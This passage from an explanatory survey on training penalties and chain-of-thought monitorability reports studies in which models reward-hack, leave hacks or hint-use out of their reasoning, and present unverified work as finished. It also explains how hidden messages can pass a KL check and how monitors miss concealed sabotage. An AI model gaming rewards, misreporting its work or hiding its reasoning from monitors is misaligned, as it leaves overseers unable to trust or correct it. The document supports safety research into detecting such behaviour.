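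Models that had not been deliberately damaged also improved. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model would give an unsafe answer. With GPT-4.1-nano as the monitor, accuracy on one set rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, weighting safe and unsafe answers equally. In a separate test on ethical judgments, the reasoning nearly doubled in length, from 33 to 61 sentences, and kept growing with further training. The extra length raises costs for developers who pay per token, so they may not want all of it.

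Anwar and colleagues checked whether the training gave models more control over how they write their reasoning, because that control could help them hide things later. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful increase. They have not yet tested whether the improvement lasts through further training that rewards evading a monitor, or whether the method works on concealment that arises naturally in stronger models.

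## What developers' reports on real models show

Developers who publish their training recipes often explain which penalties they kept and why. These reports cover larger models than most controlled experiments do, but they rarely isolate the effect of a single choice, so they are better evidence of which choices developers make than of how well those choices work.

### Who keeps the KL term

Most recent reports describe training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. Its standard form includes a KL penalty against a reference model, but developers now disagree about whether to keep the penalty.

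DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the penalty's weight was 0.001 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the reference model was replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.001 guarantees only that the optimal policy's divergence is at most 1,000 nats. This is a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards, but a bound that large gives no useful protection against rare events. Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty further. By the earlier formula for reference resets, five rounds at a weight of 0.001 have the same optimum as one round at 0.0002.

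Smaller projects use very different weights. *Euston* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be less sycophantic about mathematics, also used 0.001. The paper describes this weight as low and says the model's general abilities were tested separately because the policy was free to move. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a project on peer review, used a fully frozen reference and a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. The same weight gave the 10-nat limit in the earlier example.

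Other developers have dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls this common practice and cites three works from the same year, among them GLM-4.5 and DAPO. Its researchers wanted less restricted updates and found that removing the penalty did not cause over-optimization or instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping it because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of the two available graphics processors.

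*Learn from the Gap* (2026) attributes the trend to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. Clipping compares the policy with the recent version that generated the current batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen by a set factor, the objective gives no reward for raising it further in that batch. But the next batch starts from the new probability, so clipping does not limit the total distance from the starting model. If a token could rise by 20% per batch, fifty batches could make it about 9,000 times more likely.

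*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse, with errors increasing during training. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current data, so the result supports taking small steps more than using a frozen reference.

Developers who dropped the KL penalty cite performance, memory and stability. These reasons don't show whether dropping it is safe, because a stable training run can still make a rare harmful output much more common. Olmo 3's result also comes from training that relied heavily on automatic checks, where the penalty was least useful in the earlier experiments. All these reports come from developers who publish their methods, so they are weak evidence about the largest closed models.

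### A penalty that pointed the wrong way

DeepSeek still used a KL penalty a year after R1, but varied its strength by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics. It also corrects an error in how K3, a common estimator, computes the penalty's gradient.

Suppose the policy samples a token that it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gave 0.1. The ratio is 100, so the original estimator pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 100 − 1 = 99. The corrected estimator uses the natural logarithm of the ratio as the weight, which is about 4.6. DeepSeek found that the very large weights made updates noisy, and that the noise built up and degraded the model's answers.

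The error also matters for safety because it changes what the penalty discourages. The original weight is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, minus 1. Averaging over the tokens the policy writes multiplies this weight by the policy's probability, leaving the reference probability minus the policy's probability. This gives the update that would reduce KL(reference ‖ policy), whereas the proofs use KL(policy ‖ reference).

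If a policy writes a bad text 5% of the time that the reference model would write one time in a million, and otherwise copies the reference model, KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.49 nats. It would be larger if the reference model wrote the text even more rarely. KL(reference ‖ policy) is only 0.05 nats and would hardly change. A run with the original estimator therefore has much less protection against rare bad outputs than its penalty weight implies. The error may also explain part of the benefit that some developers saw from removing the term, though nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

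DeepSeek-V3.2's training also excluded the least likely tokens when the model generated answers, then applied the same exclusions in the update step. DeepSeek found that this helped keep the language consistent. The rule stops training from rewarding tokens that are very unlikely under the current policy. However, that policy changes during training, so a token excluded at one point could become acceptable later.

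### Does the KL term keep solutions ordinary?

Game-playing agents of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score points, as the leaning robot did in Carey's experiments. Language models seem to do this less often, possibly because their training keeps them close to a model that imitates people. If so, developers who drop the KL term may be removing an important safety feature without noticing.

The reports suggest that the frozen reference is not the main cause, since Olmo 3's developers removed it and saw no over-optimization. Starting from a human-like model could still matter a lot, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy tries. DeepSeek's R1 training used 512 answers per step. At that rate, a strategy the model produces once in a million answers would appear about once in 2,000 steps, with or without a KL term. An agent that starts with random moves has no initial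 preference for ordinary behavior.

This protection is weaker when the policy can reach a strange strategy gradually. Each small step may earn slightly more reward and make the next step more likely. Clipping doesn't prevent this, and a penalty of 0.001 barely discourages it.

Some researchers also doubt that a KL term restrains a model's plans as much as its wording. They think it mainly prevents gibberish, and that a model can still write several elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to a blatant hack. A calculation supports this view. Suppose the reference model would decide to exploit a faulty test once in a thousand attempts, and that everything it writes after that decision is ordinary for someone carrying out the plan. Always making this decision adds about 6.9 nats to a policy's divergence, however long the program is. With a KL weight of 0.001, the penalty is 0.007 units of reward.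 With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.69, which might be enough to discourage the hack if passing the test earns one unit.

The difference from older agents may also be smaller than it seems. A program that passes the visible tests without solving the problem is the same kind of failure as the leaning robot, but it looks like normal code, so researchers who judge strangeness by reading the output will tend to overlook it.

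### How readable production models' reasoning is

Studies differ on how readable released models' reasoning is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and found Claude models notably more legible than R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (a reasoning model from the Qwen family). Among similarly trained models, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

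The study also cut reasoning off at a legibility threshold, which reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggests the illegible parts helped. But the cut also shortened the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the strange wording itself was useful. The same ideas in plain English might have helped just as much.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a much more reassuring result in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer). The table gives the averages as percentages of the maximum.

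| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

R1 appears in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. One likely cause is that Emmons and colleagues scored only reasoning that led to correct answers, to keep confusion on hard problems from counting as poor legibility. But if a model solves 20% of a difficult set, the score leaves out its reasoning on the other 80%, probably including much of the least legible. A developer who wants to catch a model misbehaving needs to read its failed attempts too.

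The scoring model could also have overrated legibility, though Emmons and colleagues checked for this. They damaged good reasoning by encoding it, replacing words with nonsense or imitating the odd style of earlier models, and legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50%. Some readers of the 14-model study suspected that the companies hosting the models had caused the garbled text. The study's author responded with further results, but the sceptics remain unconvinced.

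OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of strange language. Its reasoning included phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." It used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text, and more often on science questions than in tests for scheming. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same odd vocabulary.

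If web text is a fair stand-in for the reference model, a word that has become 60,000 times more likely adds about 11 nats each time the model writes it. At a penalty weight of 0.001, this reduces the reward by 0.011 per occurrence. If one token in a thousand is such a word, the average surprise rises by about 0.011 nats per token. A KL term as weak as R1's would therefore have done little to prevent this vocabulary, and a check on average perplexity would probably miss it.

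Later OpenAI models also mixed languages more. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, found non-Latin script in 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a monitor that reads several languages could still follow them. They were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops, which suggests that some of the mixing was a sign of malfunction.

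### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether o3's language is a normal result of reinforcement learning or an accident of OpenAI's training. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who talked on The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* about reading large amounts of raw reasoning, thinks drift is the default when training rewards only the outcome. Unless something in the training prevents it, Schoen expects familiar words to gradually acquire new meanings, though not an entirely new language to emerge. Words change in the same way in private notes and among groups of speakers who lose contact.

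Schoen's best evidence comes from versions of o3 before its safety training. These versions already used words with shifted meanings but mostly lacked the extreme repetition, which seems to have appeared during safety training, when OpenAI trained directly on chains of thought. The shift in meaning therefore can't be a side effect of safety training, although the repetition probably is. R1-Zero's mixing of languages also supports the claim. DeepSeek added readable examples when it trained R1.

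Sceptics reply that no other developer's models write like o3. They have read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and many other models, some more capable than o3, and found it much closer to ordinary English. They think a model's starting point largely determines its style. A model that begins with readable reasoning will probably keep it, and a model that learns from an earlier model's reasoning will pick up its style. If OpenAI used o3's reasoning to prepare the GPT-5 models, the odd words in their reasoning have the same origin as o3's, and counting each model separately would exaggerate the evidence.

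DeepSeek-V3.2 is a useful test case because DeepSeek penalized long answers. As its reasoning on logic puzzles went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated names. The abbreviations often saved no tokens, which is evidence against reading them as the start of an efficient private code. "Dog" takes one token, while the model's abbreviation, "Dg", takes two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the words written out.

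Imitation of human notes would explain this better than a search for efficiency. In another chain of thought, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that had the right sound. People make that mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, which a language model doesn't do. The sceptics conclude that the model learned its shorthand from people. If they are right, a reference model trained on the same kinds of notes might assign the shorthand a fairly high likelihood, and a likelihood penalty would not remove it.

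Much of the argument depends on training that outsiders can't see. Claude's readable reasoning would support the sceptics if training had put no pressure on it, but Anthropic directly supervised reasoning in earlier models and says it stopped from Claude 4.5 onward. Those later models still learned from earlier models' reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and some of their own reasoning was accidentally shown to the graders. This history fits both Schoen's view that Claude's readable reasoning is a product of that pressure and the sceptics' view that the inherited examples gave Claude a good starting point.

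The sceptics also object that Schoen's view is hard to test. If unreadable reasoning is evidence of drift and readable reasoning is a sign of hidden intervention, no observation of a released model could count against the view. The objection is fair, but the sceptics' own view has a similar problem, since they can attribute any model's unreadable reasoning to a bad starting point. Two companies' models differ in data, starting examples, length penalties and safety training, and comparing the finished models cannot separate the effects of these differences.

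A better test would train copies of one model from the same starting point, vary only the pressure on reasoning, and measure how word meanings shift during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate such discussions. The framework could help with this dispute, but neither side has this comparison yet for a production-scale model.

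### Google's accidental penalty

Google has published a comparison closer to that standard, although it concerns honesty about shortcuts rather than drift. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google states in its safety report on the model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that this was a small run and not part of any production model.

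During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures imply that unmentioned hacks increased more than the percentages suggest. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. This is approximate, because solution features measure hacking only indirectly. Still, to anyone who tracked only the suspicious words, hacking would have appeared to fall by more than half while it actually became more common.

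In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. But this is only one pair of small runs, and how much concealment grows may differ for other models or rewards.

In the accident, the grader lowered the reward when reasoning revealed a shortcut, however natural the wording was. The result therefore doesn't show that a fluency penalty causes concealment. It does show that a model can easily satisfy such a penalty while concealing a hack, because reasoning that leaves out the hack can still be fluent. A likelihood penalty could also create some pressure to conceal hacks, though less, if the reference model rarely writes open admissions of cheating.

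Some models may be better than others at controlling what their reasoning reveals. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all other current models on a test of chain-of-thought control, and that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. Such control could make it easier for a model to leave something out of its reasoning while keeping it readable, although the test does not show that a model would do this.

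### Policies on training against reasoning

Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had already published related evidence in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that another model could detect o3-mini's reward hacking by reading its chain of thought. They warned that strongly penalizing incriminating reasoning during training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

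Developers still put some pressure on reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2's training rewarded consistent language and penalized length. Language rewards affect how the model writes, so they are less likely than Google's accidental penalty to hide a bad plan. A length penalty is harder to classify, because a sentence in which the model admits a shortcut may be among the easiest to cut.

Pressure on outputs alone can also affect reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles and, in some runs, penalized certain words only in the final output. They explained that the effect can arise because innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. Rewarding the answer therefore also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

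All these policies concern reasoning that a model writes down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed news reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, the technique can interfere with monitoring, though the original report said this was not an observed problem with Astra. A likelihood penalty on the chain of thought has no effect on reasoning that never becomes text. If more of the reasoning happens outside the text, the written part could remain fluent but reveal less about what the model will do.

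## Whether natural text is honest text

The methods in the earlier sections all treat ordinary-looking text as safer than strange text. How much this helps against deception depends on how strongly four properties of a text are correlated. A text is likely if the reference model gives it a high probability, readable if a person can follow it, and true if its claims about the world are correct. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer.

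A text can be likely and readable but neither true nor faithful to the reasoning behind it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, describes an example from DeepSeek-R1. The model was given a multiple-choice question about diabetic patients, with a misleading hint that pointed to option D. Its reasoning included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B, but it chose D, the claim that mineral crusts are less likely to form on these patients' catheters. It told the user that diabetics often produce more dilute urine, which lowers the concentration of the minerals. This mechanism appeared nowhere in the reasoning, and the conclusion is wrong. Young did not measure the answer's perplexity, but it would probably be low under a reference model because the answer reads like a medical textbook.

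If a model copies the right answer from a leaked key and then writes a correct derivation, the derivation is true but unfaithful. The explanation "I chose D because the professor said so" is faithful even when D is wrong. Some of the garbled shorthand in the previous section may also have been faithful, although it was neither likely nor readable.

The high legibility scores in the previous section are therefore weak evidence of honesty. Emmons and colleagues deliberately kept faithfulness out of their measures because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check it. Confused reasoning that reveals nothing about the final answer can get full marks for legibility. Their coverage score doesn't penalize reasoning that contradicts the answer. On multiple-choice questions, it also gives full marks when the model states in its reasoning that it guessed at random, and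 they warn that a model could exploit this rule.

### Familiar falsehoods

Many false statements are likely because people often write them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood under the model's training data. The paper includes 817 questions written to elicit such answers, on topics such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative.

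The best model in the study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues contrast imitative falsehoods, which reproduce misconceptions found in human writing, with errors that come from learning too little, such as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. A better model of human writing should make fewer errors of the second kind, but it should also reproduce human misconceptions more accurately, so improving the reference model does not fix imitative falsehoods.

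The multiple-choice version of the test measures likelihood directly, without having the models write answers. The researchers computed the likelihood each model assigned to each true and false answer, then scored the model by the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

These models are long outdated, and the test was deliberately biased against them. Lin and colleagues discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, then used what they had learned to write more. The result shows that likelihood fails on popular misconceptions, but it may still be useful for ordinary facts, where the true statement is often also the more common one.

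*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the probability that several models assigned to the last part of statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. In a statement about a city's location, for example, the last part was the name of the country. True and false statements generally received the highest probabilities, followed by statements from fiction and then statements about invented things. In these tests, likelihood was much better at distinguishing familiar statements from unfamiliar ones than at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

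Comparing two likelihoods may still give a developer information about truth. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) takes a claim's log-likelihood after a prompt that calls for factual text and subtracts its log-likelihood after a prompt that calls for non-factual text. It then divides by the claim's length and averages over five pairs of prompts. In an invented example, a popular myth has a surprise (negative log-likelihood) of 12 nats after the factual prompt and 11 after the non-factual one, while an obscure truth has 30 and 33. Likelihood after the factual prompt alone favors the myth by 18 nats. Before dividing by length, the contrast scores the myth at −1 and the truth at 3, because subtracting removes most of the effect of familiarity.

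A KL penalty or perplexity filter makes no such comparison. The comparison also depends on the model having learned which claims careful writers reject, so a falsehood that nearly everyone states as fact would probably pass.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

A text can also contain a message that its readers don't notice. Cryptographers call this steganography, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defines its security with the same quantity that the KL penalty uses. Let C be the distribution of innocent texts and S the distribution of texts with a hidden message, as they appear to an observer who lacks the secret key. The system is ε-secure against an observer who only reads if

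KL(C ‖ S) ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

The KL penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reference model. The direction doesn't matter at zero, because either divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model represents innocent text, a perfectly hidden message adds nothing to the penalty. For example, suppose the reference model writes "happy to help" and "glad to help" equally often. A policy could choose between them by combining one bit of a message with a random secret bit shared with the recipient. To everyone else, the phrases would still appear equally often, so a KL constraint alone can't exclude the message, however strict it is.

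### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

Most tests of faithfulness introduce an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In the best-known, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

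*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The kind of hint also mattered:

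| Hint | Cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Models were more open about breaking rules than about giving in to social pressure, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone looking for misconduct.

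The absolute rates are much less certain than the differences between hints might suggest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same cases with a second method, which began with keyword rules, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to report.

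Young's other study examines how much a reader would miss by seeing only the final answer. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words associated with that hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
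| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore find no sign of the hint in 67.2% of these cases. In 55.4% of all cases, the reasoning contained keywords that the answer left out, which is 63% of the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning contained them. The gap ranged from 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Much of this gap may not be concealment. The prompt asked models to select exactly one answer, and models such as GPT-OSS-120B often replied with a single letter and no explanation. Some of the keywords, such as "source," "pattern" and "evaluation," are also common words that can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint. Young did find some deliberate omissions, though. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning included a plan not to state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion."

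A similar gap appears in more realistic work. Anwar and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 in which the Sol model lacked the tools for a task. Sol noted this in its reasoning and often considered telling the user, but its final reply could present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would proceed as if it had made the changes. A monitor could use that statement to predict the false report, whereas Sol's more honest-sounding reasoning would suggest an honest one.

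### Influences on necessary reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that omissions persist even when a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning. This counts against a fairly innocent explanation of the results above, which is that a model can use a statement like "the answer is D" without writing anything down, so its reasoning may only justify an answer it has already reached. If that explanation were right, omissions should disappear on these harder tasks.

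In their main test, they asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid patients from 22 details such as age, medication and laboratory values. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one detail from the prompt and measured how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis, sampling at least a thousand chains of thought where the comparison mattered.

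The difference gives a lower bound on the detail's influence. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it. Without that detail, it could have produced at most 40 of every 50 correct answers, so the patient's sex must have affected at least 10 of them, or 20%.

In the experiment, this bound averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field labeled "query on thyroxine." The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason for the diagnosis. It often listed the patient's details at the start, so a monitor could see the patient's sex but would find no sign that it affected the diagnosis.

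Bürger and colleagues also checked whether the model had added the detail only at the last moment. They took reasoning written without it, found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the detail there. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come from changes in what the model wrote as it reasoned.

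The influences were harmless and fairly small, and the largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters. Their method also makes the debatable assumption that a detail with this much effect is a key factor the reasoning should mention. But the same pattern would be worrying if the unmentioned factor were an applicant's race or the company that made the product under review. A reference model would assign high likelihood to the resulting text, since each step is an ordinary remark about a patient and only the balance between the remarks has shifted.

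### How fluency affects readers

Readers may also trust fluent text more than they should. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read, even though the color had nothing to do with the content. The experiment varied how easily people could see the words, not how natural the wording was, so it is only indirect evidence about fluent reasoning.

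Wen, Zhong and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes per question to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made answers more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on a reading-comprehension task and 18 points on a programming task. People with more time or better tools might have done better, but many real users check less carefully than these evaluators.

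Readable reasoning appeals to researchers too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them also treated the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among the 42 medical papers and 63% among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, both small groups.

A fluency penalty could make this problem worse. When reasoning is garbled, readers can at least see that something is wrong. If training removes the garbling without making the reasoning more faithful, readers lose that warning and may trust the text more.

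### What a monitor needs from the text

Even honest reasoning is useful for oversight only if a monitor can detect dangerous behavior from it, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what this requires. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The mutual information between reasoning and output given the prompt, which earlier served as a training reward, is written I(O; Z | X). It splits into two parts:

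I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first term on the right is information about cheating, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Neither can be negative, so if the reasoning and the output share no information, both terms are zero and the reasoning cannot help the monitor.

Information in the reasoning about the program is not sufficient for detecting cheating, because all of it may be about something else. Suppose a model writes a program in one of two styles and independently either cheats or doesn't, with a probability of one half for each option. Its reasoning always identifies the style but contains nothing about cheating. The reasoning then carries ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the program. But even a perfect monitor would be right about cheating only half the time, the same as without the reasoning.

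Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)). For example, if the reasoning contains 0.005 nats of information about cheating, the gain is at most ten percentage points.

Reading the reasoning may not improve accuracy even when the reasoning contains such information. Suppose a model cheats 30% of the time after one kind of reasoning and 5% of the time after another. The best guess in both cases is that it didn't cheat, so reading the reasoning never changes the guess. A developer could still use the difference to decide which programs to inspect first, so accuracy understates the value of the reasoning here.

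Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. They can wrongly predict what the model will do after a given chain of thought, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. A private code would cause this. They can also misjudge whether an output counts as cheating, even when given the output, which is called elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to reason in a private code. A monitor built from the same model would have no information gap, but it could still make elicitation errors.

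A likelihood penalty might narrow the information gap, since a monitor trained on ordinary language will better predict what follows from it. But the penalty does not ensure that the reasoning contains information about cheating. A policy could copy the reference model's reasoning exactly and then decide at random whether to cheat. Its reasoning would have zero divergence from the reference model's, and a monitor could learn nothing from it about when the policy cheats. A penalty that also covered the output would restrict the cheating itself, but the earlier proofs guarantee only a loose limit.

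In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model came close to doing this. It earned reward for correct answers to difficult mathematics problems and, because of a deliberate flaw, for any negative number. A second reward came from a monitor that checked its reasoning for signs of hacking. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for shared information, as in the training methods described earlier, reduced this behavior.

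A more capable monitor can't recover information that a model leaves out of its reasoning. When Yan and Hewitt replaced their monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6-luna, two measures of monitorability rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the task where models secretly favored Gemini's responses, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which model had written a response.

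### How informative reasoning is in practice

Reasoning can be unfaithful in many small ways and still give a monitor the information it needs. The strongest evidence for this is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR first repeated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same low rates. It then changed the test so that following a hint required some work. For example, a hint might give the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

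METR used mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful.

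METR also built a detector that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial and the reasoning often failed to mention it. When a model states the answer to a very hard problem without solving it, the reasoning visibly lacks a solution, whatever explanation the model offers. METR gives the example of a model that credits divine inspiration, which is unfaithful, but any reader can tell that the model did not do the mathematics.

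The test favored the detector in some ways. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. Using a clue on an impossible problem also leaves more obvious traces than a subtle bias does. If only one run in a thousand involved misconduct, there would be about 38 false alarms for each real case, which is the same problem perplexity filters have.

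Explanations also help observers predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. Removing 30% of the errors, for example, would raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%. The results were similar when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

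A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some self-knowledge and are not just plausible accounts that any capable model could generate.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations still led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or steer it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men. Its first explanation was conventional and easy to read, but a reader who relied on it would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would let the car continue again.

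The practical alternative to reading a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct is to look only at what it does. Young's keyword counts suggest how much that misses: the reasoning contained signs of the hint in 88% of cases, and the answers in only 33%. Baker and colleagues' 2025 study of reward hacking in programming tasks likewise found that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught far more than one that saw only actions. *CoT Red-Handed* (2025), by Arnav and colleagues, tested monitors on models instructed to carry out hidden sabotage. Reading the reasoning helped most when the sabotage was subtle. When it was obvious, a convincing excuse in the reasoning could cause the monitor to miss sabotage it would otherwise have flagged. Scoring the reasoning and the actions separately and combining the scores worked better than scoring either alone.

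METR's results seem to conflict with those of Bürger and colleagues, since reasoning was necessary in both experiments but revealed the influence only in METR's. This is likely because METR's models needed several steps to work out the clue itself, and those steps had to appear somewhere. In Bürger and colleagues' experiment, the patient's sex could influence many steps that were about something else. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes monitorable once a behavior needs enough consecutive steps of its own, provided that training hasn't taught the model to hide them, as Google's accidental penalty did.

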